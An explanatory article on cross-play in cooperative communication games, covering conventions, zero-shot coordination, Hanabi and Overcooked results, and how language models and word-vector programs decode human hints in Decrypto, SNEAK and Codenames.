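# Human-AI cross-play in strategic communication games

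## What is cross-play, and why can two capable players fail together?

Cross-play tests how well players who did not train together coordinate. A researcher pairs two players of different origin, such as programs from two separate training runs, or a person and a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue and answer text). They play a game in which they win or lose points together, and the researcher records the score. Cross-play is usually compared with self-play, in which an agent plays copies of itself or the partners it trained with. In this literature, an "agent" is any human or machine that picks moves.

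The two scores can differ greatly. An agent may play a cooperative game almost perfectly with its own copy and then do very badly with an unfamiliar partner who is just as good. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players may give each other only a few restricted hints. A pair that trains together can come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". This code may be a very good one, but a partner from elsewhere does not know it.

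Mixed pairs of this kind already exist outside games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites coding software such as Cursor, where agents built on different companies' models write code together.

### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such codes in his book *Convention* (1969). He starts from coordination problems, in which people can act together for mutual benefit in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet, at either restaurant, and 0 if they don't. If both choose by tossing a coin, they miss each other half the time. If they have always gone to Luigi's and each expects the other to go there again, both can go there and meet.

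For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behavior in a recurring situation is a convention when five conditions hold and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on). Everyone conforms to the regularity and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. If all but one conform, everyone prefers that the last person conform too. Finally, there is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer the last person to follow if all the others followed it. This last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well, but eating is not a convention because it has no such alternative.

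Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's definition, and an objection from Tyler Burge matters a good deal for machines. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their speech still rests on convention, although none of them knows of an alternative. An agent that has only ever played with its own copies is in much the same position. A looser definition is therefore enough for the games discussed here: a convention is a regularity that gives an action or a word a meaning between partners, where another regularity would have served as well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) also disputes the requirement of a group. It grants that Lewis's account is arguably still the received view, but argues that a single individual can form conventions too, between past and future selves. This resembles what happens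 when one program plays both seats of a game millions of times.

Much of a good player's skill carries over to a new partner, but some of it depends on conventions formed with earlier partners. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) separate rule-dependent behaviour, which the task would require of any pair, from convention-dependent behaviour, which a particular pair happened to settle on. In basketball, dribbling is rule-dependent, while pointing downwards to ask for a bounce pass is convention-dependent. A newcomer to the team already knows how to dribble but has to learn the pointing signal. A self-play score reflects both kinds of behaviour without separating them.

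### Two ways of meeting a stranger

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork, also called ad hoc coordination, as collaboration with new teammates without prior coordination. A typical example is a robot that joins a football team of unfamiliar robots. It can watch how they move, judge what each is good at, and adjust. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which extends the idea to language models, traces the field to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005.

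Zero-shot coordination is stricter because two independently trained agents must coordinate the first time they meet, with no prior agreement on how to play. For example, when self-driving cars from two manufacturers meet in a narrow tunnel, one must give way, and there is no time to learn how the other drives. The term comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Their formal version does allow the designers to agree beforehand on a general learning rule, but not on strategies for the particular game.

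A person playing with a language model fits neither description exactly. Nobody trained that person by an agreed learning rule, so the formal zero-shot setting assumes more common ground than exists. But most games last longer than one move, and people adapt while they play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call the zero-shot setting a stepping stone towards human-AI coordination, which seems about right.

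### The lever game

Hu and colleagues use a small game to show why skill is not enough. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each must pull one without talking to the other. They get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are identical, so neither player has a reason to prefer one. Whichever lever the first player pulls, the second pulls the same one with probability 1/10, so their expected score is 0.1.

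If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, an agent that trains with its own copy will never settle on it, because the copy can follow it to any of the nine better levers and both collect the full point. Which of the nine they settle on varies by chance between training runs. When two such agents from separate runs meet, they match with probability 1/9, so their expected score is about 0.11. Two players who both reason that they need a lever the other can single out will both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a different payoff, and they will score 0.9 every time.

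| How both players choose | Chance of a match | Points for a match | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among ten levers that pay 1 | 1/10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| At random among the nine levers that pay 1 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| The single lever that pays 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game with self-play and with Other-Play, their method for finding strategies that still work when the game is relabelled. The self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed almost completely with partners from other runs. The Other-Play agents scored 0.9 in both conditions.

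The odd lever is a good choice only if the partner might choose it too. It earns nothing against someone who always pulls one of the other nine. Suppose the partner pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks at random among the nine. Pulling the odd lever then earns 0.9q on average, and pulling one of the others earns (1 − q)/9. The odd lever earns more when q exceeds roughly 0.11, so a player who thinks there is even a one-in-eight chance that the partner will pull it should pull it too.

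Hu and colleagues deliberately leave the levers unlabeled. If one lever were painted red, most people would probably pull it, even though the paint wouldn't change the payoff. Such options, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960, are usually called focal points. Players choose them because they expect them to stand out to others as well, so focal points depend on what the players have in common. People and language models play with words rather than unlabeled levers, and the associations each side has with those words can help the pair or mislead it.

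### Reading a cross-play matrix

Researchers usually present the results in a table with one row and one column for each agent. Each cell shows the average score when the row's agent plays in the first seat and the column's agent plays in the second. The scores below are invented, for three imaginary agents in a game with a maximum of 10 points.

| First player | With A second | With B second | With C second |
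|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| **B** | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| **C** | 8 | 3 | 9 |

*Invented scores, for illustration only.*

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is self-play, with a mean of 9. The other six cells are cross-play, with a mean of about 3.8 (23 divided by 6). The difference, about 5.2 points, is the cross-play gap. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap this way and gives the usual interpretation, that a small gap means agents do about as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones, while a large gap means they rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions from training.

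The average hides differences between pairings, though. In the invented table, A and C score 7 and 8 together, presumably because they developed similar conventions, while B fails with both. Judged only by its cross-play scores, B might look like a weak player, but it scores 9 with its own copy. Yu and colleagues found similar unevenness in real agents and tried to explain it. They trained 30 Hanabi agents by three methods, played all 900 pairings, and measured how often each new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner. Scores rose almost in a straight line with that similarity (correlations between 0.87 and 0.91). A correlation does not settle the cause, but this one is what we would expect if clashing conventions account for most of the lost points.

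A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores means little if the self-play scores are low. One training scheme that Hu and colleagues tried and dropped produced agents that played Hanabi so badly that they scored about 1 point out of 25 both with themselves and with each other, which made the gap zero. To avoid this problem, Wolski and colleagues discard any training set-up whose self-play score falls below a threshold, which removed 11 of their 22.

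The cross-play gap depends on the task as well as the agents, and some tasks show no gap among competent agents. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports five-by-five matrices for simulated drivers from different training runs, and the results for drivers from different runs match those for drivers from the same run. Perhaps the road layout determines most of what a driver has to do, leaving little to convention.

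Cross-play also depends on how different the partners are. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) distinguishes cross-play between agents produced independently by the same algorithm from cross-play between agents produced by different algorithms. Its definitions allow either player to be a person. A person differs more from an AI agent than a second agent produced by the same algorithm does.

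### Overcooked in 2019, Hanabi in 2020

The problem became hard to ignore around 2019, in agents that had learned by trial and error and used no language. By then, self-play had produced programs that beat strong humans at Go and other competitive games without playing a human in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained why this success need not extend to cooperation. In a two-player contest, a program that expects a perfect opponent can only gain from a human mistake. In their small example, it plans for 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In a cooperative game, the same expectation can hurt both players. The program aims for a joint reward of 8, but the human does something else and both receive 1.

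They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. Agents trained in self-play did very well when paired with themselves. They did drastically worse with a human proxy, a program trained on recorded human games to stand in for a person. They also did worse with the proxy than an agent that had trained with a separate model of human play. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In another, they would walk round the counter in only one direction and kept bumping into the partner until the partner gave way.

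A study with 60 people found the same pattern in a weaker form. The agent trained with a model of human play beat the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues guess that the difference shrank because real people, unlike the proxy, can work out what a partner that doesn't adapt is doing and adjust to it. If so, a decent joint score may mean that the person did most of the coordinating. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played the same game with agents from six training methods.

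A year later Hu and colleagues showed that the failure also occurs between AI agents. They trained twelve Hanabi agents with one existing method, varying only the random starting point and some details of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 of 25 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second". The drop was smaller for another self-play model, from 23.99 to 20.99, when Hu and colleagues paired it with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point.

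### The same failure in language models

Those agents had no language to draw on. Language models might do better, because they have read about human customs and can reason about a partner in plain English. Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine very small games. In one, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game immediately and earn 1 point.

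Either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog" would work perfectly if both players share it. With a stranger who is equally likely to hold either convention, using the light scores +10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of 0, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. As in the lever game, the safe option scores less than a lucky match.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with unfamiliar partners and should aim for a high cross-play score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still consistently used "on" for cat, which worked when it played with a copy of itself. In one failed game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing as Bob, read "on" as dog and called that the natural convention. Before choosing a code, Gemini had written in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either one. Scores across different pairs of models fell well below the safe 5.

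Greater ability did not reliably help. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe choice while several stronger ones missed it. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Playing with a copy of itself did not guarantee that a model would coordinate either. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of about 75%, and it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Hayler and colleagues caution that a model may reason badly about its partner's beliefs or may fail to notice that no shared convention exists, and that they cannot distinguish these causes with this game.

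### Four kinds of game

Research on people and language models mostly uses four kinds of games, all richer than this one. In hidden-code games such as Decrypto, one player gives word hints to a secret code, and a teammate must recover it while an opponent listens in. In repeated reference games, one player describes an item and another picks it out of a set, and they repeat this with the same items so that they can settle on short names. Silent matching games forbid messages and reward players only when both choose the same option. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on several of these. Card games with restricted hints, above all Hanabi, allow so few messages that players have to read more into a hint than it literally says.

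## How well do language models decode clues that people wrote for each other?

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, turned the board game Decrypto into a test for language models. They also recorded people playing the game in pairs and tested whether models could work out what the people's hints meant.

### The rules

Lupu and colleagues use a three-player version of the game, in which an encoder and a decoder play as a team against an interceptor. The team shares four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same for the whole game. The keywords come from a list of 680 words, which allows more than 8.8 billion combinations, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised a particular game.

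On each turn the encoder receives a secret code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible codes, and none repeats within a game. The encoder then publicly gives one hint for each digit, in order. The decoder, who knows the keywords, and the interceptor, who doesn't, each guess the code. Afterwards everyone sees the code and both guesses.

If the decoder guesses wrong, the team gets a miscommunication token. If the interceptor guesses correctly, it gets an intercept token. Both can happen in the same turn. The team loses when it gets a second miscommunication token or the interceptor gets a second intercept token, and it wins if neither happens within eight turns.

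A hint is one or two real words. It must refer to the keyword's meaning, not its spelling or pronunciation, and draw on publicly available knowledge. This rules out private jokes but allows popular songs, technical terms and recent news.

After each turn, everyone learns the code, and so which number each hint belonged to. The interceptor uses this record, the hint history, to guess later codes. On the first turn it is empty, and the interceptor has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the code. By the fifth turn it contains twelve hints, an average of three for each keyword.

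### An example turn

In Lupu and colleagues' example, the keywords are "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". After three turns, the hint history looks like this. The interceptor sees the numbers and the hints but not the keywords.

| Number | Keyword (secret) | Hints so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | star | sun, fame |
| 2 | jazz | tempo, bass |
| 3 | thunder | lightning, Zeus |
| 4 | plane | wing, turbulence, takeoff |

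On the third turn, the code was 2-3-4 and the hints were "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The interceptor placed the last two correctly but assigned "bass" to number 1, so the guess failed.

On the fourth turn the encoder gives the hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC", and the code is 4-1-3. "Two" stands for "plane" because a geometric plane has two dimensions. "Clone" stands for "star" because users of GitHub, a website for sharing software code, can clone a project or star it. AC/DC is a rock band whose song "Thunderstruck" begins with repeated chants of "thunder".

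The interceptor can do little with "two", because all the earlier hints for number 4 are about aircraft. "AC/DC" is riskier because it could belong with "lightning", since the letters also stand for two kinds of electric current, or with "tempo" and "bass". The decoder faces a similar problem, because a band's name might point to "jazz" as easily as to "thunder".

These hints also depend on guesses about the partner. Lupu and colleagues wrote them for their own readers, and assumed that many would have some mathematical background and know GitHub. Readers who don't know GitHub might still think of the clone troopers of *Star Wars* when they see "clone", which also leads to the right answer.

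### Why count turns as well as wins?

If the encoder had used "aircraft" for "plane", the decoder would have understood it at once, but an interceptor who had already seen "wing", "turbulence" and "takeoff" would also have connected it to those clues. A very obscure clue is safe from the interceptor, but the decoder may not understand it either. The best balance changes during the game. If there has been no intercept before the eighth turn, one on that turn does no harm, so the encoder can be as obvious as necessary.

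Even a good decoder will often lose an eight-turn game. If the decoder understands each turn with probability p, and the turns are independent, the chance of at most one miscommunication is p⁸ + 8p⁷(1 − p). This is 81% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.8, before counting any intercepts.

Lupu and colleagues found the win rate uninformative for teams of language models because these teams hardly ever won, so they also report the average number of turns per game, which can range from 2 to 8. Two teams that lose every game may still differ a lot in how many turns they last, and both kinds of failure shorten the game.

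Teams whose games last equally long can lose for different reasons, though. One of the decoders that Lupu and colleagues tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-Distill below), a fairly small model trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In their scores for each pairing, its games averaged 4.12 turns both with hints from Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and with hints from Word2Vec, a simple program that chooses words by numerical similarity. But only 3% of the games with Llama ended in miscommunication, compared with 54% of the games with Word2Vec. The team with Llama lost mainly because its hints were too easy to intercept, while the team with Word2Vec lost mainly because R1-Distill didn't understand the hints.

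### Ten human games, replayed

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which a human encoder and a human decoder played against Llama 3.1-70B, a larger version of the same Meta model. The players were not experts. They read the same instructions as the models and knew the interceptor was an AI system. They took turns at one computer while one of the authors made sure they didn't peek or talk. A pair lost after a second intercept, but kept playing until the eighth turn to produce more hints to study.

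The researchers then replayed the games with a model in place of the human decoder, keeping the human hints and the interceptor's original guesses. Each model played the ten games three times. The miscommunications in the table below are totals for the ten games, averaged over the three runs. Dividing them by the number of turns played gives the share of turns that the decoder got wrong. GloVe is a second word-similarity program, and ExploreToM-8B is a version of Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, believe or intend.

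| Decoder of human hints | Miscommunications | Share of turns | Games won | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (original games) | 11 | 16% | 40% | 6.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 12.67 | 19% | 16.67% | 6.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.67 | 34% | 6.67% | 5.53 |
| GPT-4o | 17.33 | 33% | 3.33% | 5.23 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.67 | 40% | 3.33% | 4.70 |
| R1-Distill | 19.67 | 44% | 0% | 4.43 |
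| GloVe | 20 | 65% | 0% | 3.10 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 | 67% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Word2Vec | 20 | 74% | 0% | 2.70 |
| ExploreToM-8B | 20 | 79% | 0% | 2.53 |

Total miscommunications understate the differences between the weaker decoders, because a game ends at the second miscommunication. No decoder can have more than 20 in ten games, and four reached that limit. The share of turns misunderstood shows the differences better. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood about a third of the turns, twice the human rate, and Llama 3.1-8B misunderstood two thirds. ExploreToM-8B, which had extra training on theory of mind, did worse than the model it was built from.

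Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that here wrote out its reasoning before answering, was probably somewhat worse than the human decoders, but ten games are too few to establish by how much. It won 17% of its games, while the people won 40%. Their error rates were closer, with Claude misunderstanding 19% of turns and the people 16%. By the formula above, those rates would give chances of about 52% and 63% of getting through eight turns with at most one miscommunication, a much smaller difference than the one in win rates. The error that Lupu and colleagues report for Claude's win rate also implies that its three runs produced one, one and three wins, so in its best run it won only one game fewer than the human decoders did.

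Ten games are very few for estimating a win rate. For 4 wins in 10, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 17% to 69%. Running each model three times doesn't solve this, because every run uses the same ten sets of human hints. The errors in the original table therefore reflect the randomness in a model's answers, but not how much another ten human games might have differed. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that their human study is limited in scope and don't claim that their players represent human ability in general.

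The human decoders also had some advantages over the models. In the original games, the encoder saw the decoder's guess after every turn, so an encoder whose partner had missed a reference to a song could avoid music next time. In the replay, the hints were already fixed, so a model that misunderstood one kind of hint would keep getting hints of that kind. The human encoder was also in the same room as the human decoder and could choose references to suit that person.

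Another problem is that play apparently stopped after a second miscommunication, though it continued after a second intercept. Games that people lost through miscommunication therefore contain no later hints, so a model that decoded such a game better than the human did could not play on.

The replay tests whether a model can follow hints exchanged by two people, so it measures overhearing as much as teamwork. A live human partner might bring out better or worse play. Lupu and colleagues also didn't test the opposite pairing, in which a model gives the hints and a person decodes them.

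### When the model is the eavesdropper

The same recordings can test models as interceptors. The human encoder's hints and the decoder's guesses stay as recorded, and a model that doesn't know the keywords tries to guess the code. The encoder's inability to adapt matters less here because the hints were never meant to help the interceptor. However, a live encoder might have become more careful after an intercept.

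| Interceptor against human teams | Intercepts in ten games | Games the people won | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.00 | 20% | 6.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 14.00 | 20% | 6.30 |
| R1-Distill | 10.67 | 30% | 6.33 |
| GPT-4o | 10.00 | 36.67% | 6.50 |
| GloVe | 9.00 | 20% | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 8.33 | 46.67% | 6.80 |
| Word2Vec | 8.00 | 40% | 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.33 | 46.67% | 6.97 |
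| ExploreToM-8B | 4.00 | 43.33% | 6.90 |

DeepSeek-R1 made the most intercepts, although as a decoder it had misunderstood a third of the turns. A decoder connects each hint to a known keyword, while an interceptor looks for what that hint has in common with earlier ones.

This table lists 8.33 intercepts for Llama 3.1-70B, but the model made 12 in the original games with the same hints. The difference gives an idea of how much chance is involved. The standard deviation across its three replays was about three intercepts, so a result of 12 is unremarkable.

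In Lupu and colleagues' results table, novice humans had a 20% win rate against the two strongest interceptors, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their text reports 33% "against even the strongest Eve agents" (Eve is their name for the interceptor), which the table doesn't support. The 33% may refer to the smaller set of models that they also tested against each other. The strongest interceptors in that set were R1-Distill and GPT-4o, and people's win rates against them were 30% and 36.67%, an average of 33%.

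When GPT-4o was the interceptor, human teams lasted 6.50 turns on average. Teams of two copies of the same language model lasted between 3.40 and 3.94 turns, and at least 92% of their games ended in an intercept. So intercepting hints isn't easy in itself, and the models' hints must have been easier to intercept than the people's.

### Models paired with models

Lupu and colleagues tested how well models understand each other by pairing four language models in every combination of encoder and decoder. The interceptor was always Llama 3.1-70B, and each pairing played 32 games in each of three runs. The table gives the average number of turns, with the share of games that ended in miscommunication in brackets.

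| Encoder | Llama 3.1-8B decodes | Llama 3.1-70B decodes | GPT-4o decodes | R1-Distill decodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1-8B** | 3.98 (12%) | 4.03 (2%) | 4.06 (0%) | 4.12 (3%) |
| **Llama 3.1-70B** | 3.79 (10%) | 4.16 (1%) | 3.82 (0%) | 4.02 (2%) |
| **GPT-4o** | 3.90 (16%) | 4.11 (3%) | 4.00 (0%) | 4.05 (3%) |
| **R1-Distill** | 3.97 (25%) | 4.30 (4%) | 4.32 (1%) | 4.35 (3%) |

Self-play games averaged 4.12 turns, and cross-play games averaged 4.04. The difference is negligible, and Lupu and colleagues report no gap. Miscommunication depended mostly on the decoder. Llama 3.1-8B misunderstood all four encoders fairly often, including a copy of itself, while the other three decoders almost never lost a game through miscommunication.

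The small gap is weak evidence that language models already share a common code, because the scores are low everywhere, as they were for the Hanabi agents that scored about 1 point with any partner. The models lost because the interceptor understood their hints too. In one game, Llama 3.1-8B had already used "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" as hints for the keyword "house", and its next hint was "shelter". Any partner could follow that hint, and so could anyone who had read the earlier ones.

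In a sample game typed into the interface for human players, by contrast, the keywords include "issue", "device" and "condition". Their hints on the first turn are "problem", "iphone" and "pristine". On the second turn they are "github", "xbox" and "shampoo", which have little to do with the first set. A decoder needs to know that GitHub users report software faults as "issues" and that conditioner goes with shampoo. Hints like these are much harder to intercept, but they work only if the partner has the same associations.

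The models rarely gave subtle hints, so the lack of a cross-play gap is weak evidence that they would understand each other's subtle hints. Badly worded instructions probably don't explain why such hints were rare. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with each of the two Llama models, and the average game length changed little.

#### Why the ranking changed with human hints

R1-Distill did best in the games between models, where its games with its own copy were the longest, averaging 4.35 turns. With human hints, it lost every game and averaged 4.43 turns, fewer than Llama 3.1-70B (4.70) and GPT-4o (5.23). Lupu and colleagues call this surprising.

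Part of the explanation is that the two results measure different jobs. R1-Distill stood out as an encoder. When it gave hints to any of the three stronger decoders, games lasted at least 4.30 turns, longer than with any other language model as encoder. As a decoder it was ordinary, averaging about 4.1 turns across the four encoders, the same as Llama 3.1-70B. The human replay tested only decoding, so R1-Distill's skill at giving hints couldn't help it there. Its shortfall against Llama 3.1-70B is also small enough to be chance, though its shortfall against GPT-4o is less likely to be.

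The easy hints probably also hid real differences between decoders. The word-similarity programs gave less obvious hints, and with those, about 35% of GPT-4o's games ended in miscommunication, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1-70B, 53% for R1-Distill and 67% for Llama 3.1-8B. Ranking the models by game length with human hints gives the same order. Four models are too few to prove much, but games with hard-to-follow hints seem to predict how well a model will play with people better than games in which nearly every decoder succeeds.

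### Newer models

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest decoder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now several generations old. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still reports that language models lag behind humans and the word-similarity programs, but now limits the claim to "key game metrics". This narrower claim fits the results, since the word-similarity programs did very badly with human hints.

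For models from early 2026, the nearest evidence comes from a related task. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) adapts the party game *The Chameleon*, in which players must show that they know a secret word without giving it away. The model sees a category, a list of 10 to 12 words from it and the secret word, and writes a message of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret word must pick out this message from five decoys written without knowledge of the word. An opponent who doesn't know the secret word tries to identify it from the list. For example, "rabbit" is a good message for "hat", because someone who knows the secret word will think of a magician.

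Avsian and Heck score each message from 0 to 1 on usefulness to the ally and on leakage to the opponent, then multiply usefulness by (1 − leakage). They report the averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Who wrote the messages | Usefulness | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.26 | 33.81 | 59.22 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.23 | 59.23 | 34.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.41 | 69.20 | 22.23 |
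| GPT-5.4 | 63.49 | 49.88 | 21.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.32 | 11.85 | 9.54 |

Claude Opus 4.6 helped the ally almost as much as people did, but it leaked twice as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked little because its messages gave neither listener much information. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model from Google, did better than all three newer models. Its combined score rose to 40.80, still well below the human score, when it wrote a first message and then a second one based on the first, which made its hints less direct.

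These results fit the weakness in Decrypto, where models gave hints that were too obvious, but they are much weaker evidence about decoding. Three older language models played the ally and the opponent, so people's usefulness score of 91 does mean that models could recognise human clues. The task is far easier than Decrypto, though, because the ally already knows the secret and only has to find the one message that fits it.

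A newer model might well match people at decoding in Decrypto, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already came close. Lupu and colleagues published the human games and their code, so other researchers can repeat the replay with current models.

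## Why do different word associations break a shared code?

The two word-similarity programs, Word2Vec and GloVe, were among the worst decoders of human hints in Decrypto, yet each always decodes hints from its own copy correctly. Both follow a short, fixed procedure, so we can trace how the code fails when the partners differ. That is much harder with a language model.

### Words as lists of numbers

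Both programs use word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Lupu and colleagues used GloVe vectors for 2.2 million words, trained on web pages, and Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News.

The usual measure of how alike two words are is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

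sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

a · b is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented example with two-number vectors, "fire" is (3, 4), "smoke" is (4, 3) and "tax" is (4, −3). Each has length 5. The similarity of "fire" and "smoke" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the similarity of "fire" and "tax" is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Real vectors often have 300 numbers.

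A different body of text or a different training method produces different vectors, so the same word can have different neighbours in two embeddings.

### How the programs play Decrypto

The encoder picks its hints from 5,696 common nouns, all of which appear in both embeddings. For each digit of the code, it does the following:

1. It ranks the nouns by their similarity to that digit's keyword and keeps the K nearest.
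2. It removes any noun that is more similar to one of the other three keywords, and any hint it has already used in the game.
3. It picks one of the remaining nouns at random.

The decoder compares each hint with the four keywords and chooses the most similar one. The interceptor averages the vectors of the earlier hints for each number and uses that average as a stand-in for the keyword. It then matches the three hints to the four numbers to get the highest total similarity.

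Step 2 guarantees perfect decoding when the partners share their vectors, because the encoder keeps only hints for which the intended keyword ranks first, and the decoder repeats the same comparison with the same numbers. Lupu and colleagues treat such a pair as having perfect theory of mind. That seems generous, since neither program represents the other's beliefs and the two merely have the same vectors.

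When the vectors differ, the encoder checks its hints against a decoder that differs from its actual partner. The decoder that Lupu and colleagues describe also adds avoidable errors because it handles each hint separately and can assign two hints to the same keyword. Such a guess is always wrong because a code never repeats a digit. A decoder that considered all three hints together would avoid it.

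### Private codes

K controls how loosely a hint can be related to its keyword. When K is small, the hints are close associations that both programs recognise, but so does the interceptor. As K grows, the encoder uses weaker associations, which differ more between the two embeddings.

In GloVe, "oil" is the 50th nearest noun to "fire", so a GloVe encoder with K = 50 might give "oil" as a hint for "fire". In Word2Vec, "oil" isn't among the 1,000 nearest nouns. A Word2Vec decoder would still guess correctly if "oil" were closer to "fire" than to the other three keywords, but if one of those were "engine", the decoder might well choose that instead.

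Lupu and colleagues tested all four pairings of the programs at different values of K, with Llama 3.1-70B as interceptor. With large K, the matching pairs became very strong, because they still decoded every hint while the interceptor had more trouble intercepting them. But above K = 128, most of the mixed pairs' games ended in miscommunication. Language models had the same difficulty decoding the programs' hints.

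So the change that protects the code from an opponent also hides it from an unfamiliar teammate. The shared embedding works only partly like a secret key, because the trend also held when the interceptor was itself a word-vector program. Hints far from the keyword are probably also far from each other, so their average is a poor guide even for an interceptor with the right vectors.

For the games with language models and people, Lupu and colleagues set K to 16, a value at which the two embeddings still agree reasonably well. That setting affects only the hints the programs give. People chose the words for human hints, and the programs had to decode those words using their own vectors.

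GloVe and Word2Vec interpreted single human hints better than their share of correct turns suggests. GloVe got about 35% of the human turns right, but a turn counts only if all three hints are right. If errors on the three hints are independent, that corresponds to about 70% of single hints, since 0.7³ is about 0.34. For Word2Vec the figure is about 64%, while random guessing would get 25%. Both programs therefore share many associations with people, but even a modest mismatch causes many failed turns in Decrypto. A decoder that got 90% of single hints right would get 73% of turns right, and would have only about a 32% chance of getting through eight turns with at most one miscommunication.

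### Codenames

Codenames, a board game from 2015, tests the same thing without requiring secrecy. Two teams share a board of 25 words. Each team has a clue-giver, who knows which words belong to which team, and a guesser, who doesn't. Nine words belong to the starting team, eight belong to the other team, seven belong to nobody, and one is the "assassin".

On each turn, the clue-giver says one word and the number of words on the board it is meant to link. The guesser picks words one at a time, up to one more than that number. The turn ends early if the guesser picks a word that doesn't belong to the team. The first team whose words are all found wins, but a team that picks the assassin loses immediately.

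In one game, the clue was "Hogwarts, 3", and the guesser correctly chose "school", "spell" and "lion". Hogwarts is the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, and a lion is the emblem of one of its houses. Unlike an encoder in Decrypto, a clue-giver has little reason to be obscure on purpose. But a clue for three words often has to rely on weaker associations than a clue for one, so it depends more on what the partners share.

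Researchers often use a simpler version of Codenames with one team. The score is the number of turns the team needs to find its nine words, so lower is better, and a loss counts as 25. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) played 100 such games with each pairing of three word-vector agents. The "Combined" agent joins the Word2Vec and GloVe vectors end to end. The table gives the average score, with the share of games lost in brackets.

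| Clue-giver | Word2Vec guesses | GloVe guesses | Combined guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word2Vec** | 6.81 (0%) | 12.35 (22%) | 10.64 (16%) |
| **GloVe** | 12.21 (24%) | 5.24 (0%) | 5.42 (0%) |
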